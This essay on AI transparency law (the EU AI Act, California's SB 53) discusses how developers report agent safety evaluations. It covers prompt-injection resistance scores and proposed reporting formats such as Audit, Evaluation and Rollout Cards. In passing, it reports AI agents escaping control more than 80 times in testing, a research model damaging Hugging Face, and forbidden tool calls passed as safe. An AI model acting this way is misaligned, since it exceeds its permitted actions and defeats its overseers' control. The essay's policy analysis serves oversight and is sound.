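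The EU rules help the browser company more than they help its users. Signatories of the code commit to giving relevant documentation to companies that build on their models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under the code, the model's developer should also test for systemic risks with scaffolding and tools similar to those it expects people to use, so it may well test something similar to a browser agent. But the full report goes to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The office must receive it before the model reaches the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

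The browser company also has duties, because the AI Act regulates AI systems as well as models. Since August 2026, providers of systems that interact with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its stricter rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Those rules could cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that shops and answers email.

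A similar gap exists when one company makes both the model and the agent. If OpenAI builds a new agent on a model it has already reported, SB 53 requires another report only if the model is substantially modified. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Giving a model a payment tool and permission to act without approval could increase the risk more than another round of training, but it isn't clear that either the tool or the permission counts as modifying the model.

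The public reports also leave out models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 therefore required no public report on the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the state's public records law exempts these summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose information about such models' capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, some of which could go to regulators privately. The paper weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure in each category.

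### Early evidence on compliance

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the most specific allegation under it concerns OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires and committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control.

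This reply doesn't explain the missing tiers. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to summarise the assessments it makes under that framework, so the complaint looks plausible from the law's text, though it is still an allegation. The penalty would be small, at most $3 million for three violations, or 0.6% of the minimum yearly revenue for a developer to count as "large".

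Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that companies choose the rules they must follow. A developer must test its agents for catastrophic risks only if it has promised to in its framework, so the law could make these tests binding but also gives developers a reason to promise less.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Full compliance with SB 53 might not have made that number public, because the law covers only critical incidents, keeps reports of them confidential, and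 requires the state to publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* in October 2026. By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

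*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of model pages on the Hugging Face website, suggests that legal duties can produce compliance statements with little substance. It found 1,394 pages that mention the AI Act, and 1,128 of them (81%) had short statements about compliance or responsibility. These typically named who was responsible for complying without explaining how. The study covered only English text, and some publishers may comply without naming the Act, so 81% is not a rate of non-compliance.

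### Audits and federal policy

SB 53 provides no systematic way to check what developers report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California has since passed two laws on auditors, which Moses (2026) summarises in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent verification.

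Federal policy could weaken the state laws before anyone extends them to agents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal from two House members, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that in October AI companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. Meanwhile, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier AI.

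### What better reporting formats would add

Suppose the browser company publishes a result anyway, but reports only that its agent resisted 97% of prompt injections. Researchers and evaluators have proposed several formats and standards that would make this claim easier to judge.

| Proposal | What it would add to the 97% |
|---|---|
| Audit Card | Who ran the test, what access they had and who reviewed it |
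| Evaluation Card | Which benchmark, subset and metric produced the score, which settings are missing, and whether others got the same result |
| Rollout Card | Records of the runs, the scoring rule and a list of what the score left out |
| AEF-1 | Minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's work |
| Autonomy certificate | The highest autonomy level at which the agent may run with its current tools |

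*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators report their identity, the scope of the test, their methods, their access, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed the evaluation. Access matters for agents because an evaluator who could only send text to the underlying model can't have tested whether a browser agent asks for confirmation before it buys something.

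Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built software that fills in much of the record from public sources, so developers have less extra paperwork. They applied it to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. An Evaluation Card can flag these problems, but it can't supply missing settings or help with an agent that has no published results.

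A Rollout Card goes further because it preserves each run, including the tool calls. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI systems. None of them reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped beside the main score. To see why this matters, suppose that the browser company ran 500 attacks, of which 15 succeeded and 200 ended in a crash:

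15 ÷ 500 = 3% if crashes count as resisted attacks

15 ÷ 300 = 5% if crashes don't count

The company could report either 97% or 95% from the same runs. Real differences can be much larger. When Masters and colleagues rescored saved results under different rules, the scores changed by up to 20.9 percentage points. They also reanalysed a public dataset on tool safety and found forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses certified as safe. Readers could not have discovered this from the original scores alone.

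Full records can expose private data or working attacks, so the format allows a developer to redact a run or restrict access to it if the card states what is missing and why. This is more useful than a summary with unmarked gaps, but outsiders still have to trust the developer about the withheld parts.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, applies to evaluators. Among other things, it requires them to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security flaw first and discloses it publicly within 60 days. It handles flaws in a model's behaviour, such as deception, case by case, partly because many have no specific fix. It may also withhold findings if it has signed a confidentiality agreement. Such a policy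 would speed up warnings about a vulnerable browser agent only if someone had chosen to test the agent.

Of these proposals, only Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate would set a limit on an agent's autonomy. The developer would submit evidence about the agent to an outside body, which would evaluate it and certify the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the browser company would need a new certificate if it added a payment tool. This would address the main weakness of the current laws, which don't clearly require a new report when a developer adds a tool.

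Certifying agents' autonomy levels would be hard in practice. Many agents change every few weeks, and customers can add tools or switch off approvals. The certifying body would need to decide which changes matter. Otherwise, it would fall behind or approve updates without examining them. A certificate would also have to accompany a safety evaluation, since an autonomy level doesn't measure harm.

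### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

Staufer and colleagues argue that voluntary reporting is not enough, and the low rate of published agent evaluations supports them. California's legislature reached a similar conclusion about frontier models when it passed SB 53, finding that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The case for mandatory reporting is arguably stronger for agents, because frontier model developers already publish long reports, whereas the browser company has no duty to publish anything.

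Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that audits cannot achieve much until there is public evidence. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Public evidence would let competitors copy each other's safety methods and would bring in scientists with different incentives. It would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

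Her argument applies less to browser agents. An outsider can already check a claim that an agent resisted 97% of a defined set of attacks, so audits of such claims needn't wait for better science. But they do require the company to make a claim that precise, and most companies don't publish any.

Security is the most serious objection to disclosure, but SB 53 already allows redactions for this reason. A rule for agents could also allow them and still require disclosure of the number of attempts and the failure rate. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold failure rates, though they may justify withholding a system prompt or a monitor's design. Cotra accepts such limits in her own field, noting that METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

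Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. Anthropic describes the practices in SB 53 as achievable, but it has a large safety team and was already publishing system cards. The browser company would have to pay for a test environment and skilled attackers. Governments could reduce the burden by exempting agents with few users or limited tools. The revenue threshold in SB 53 would be a poor model for this, because a small company's agent can have access to thousands of people's email accounts.

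Laws also risk requiring the wrong test. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules. A law that named today's prompt injection benchmark would soon reward developers for passing an outdated test. A safer rule would require a dated result for a named version of the agent, with its tools and default permissions. It would also require a new result when the developer adds a powerful tool or stops requiring user approval.
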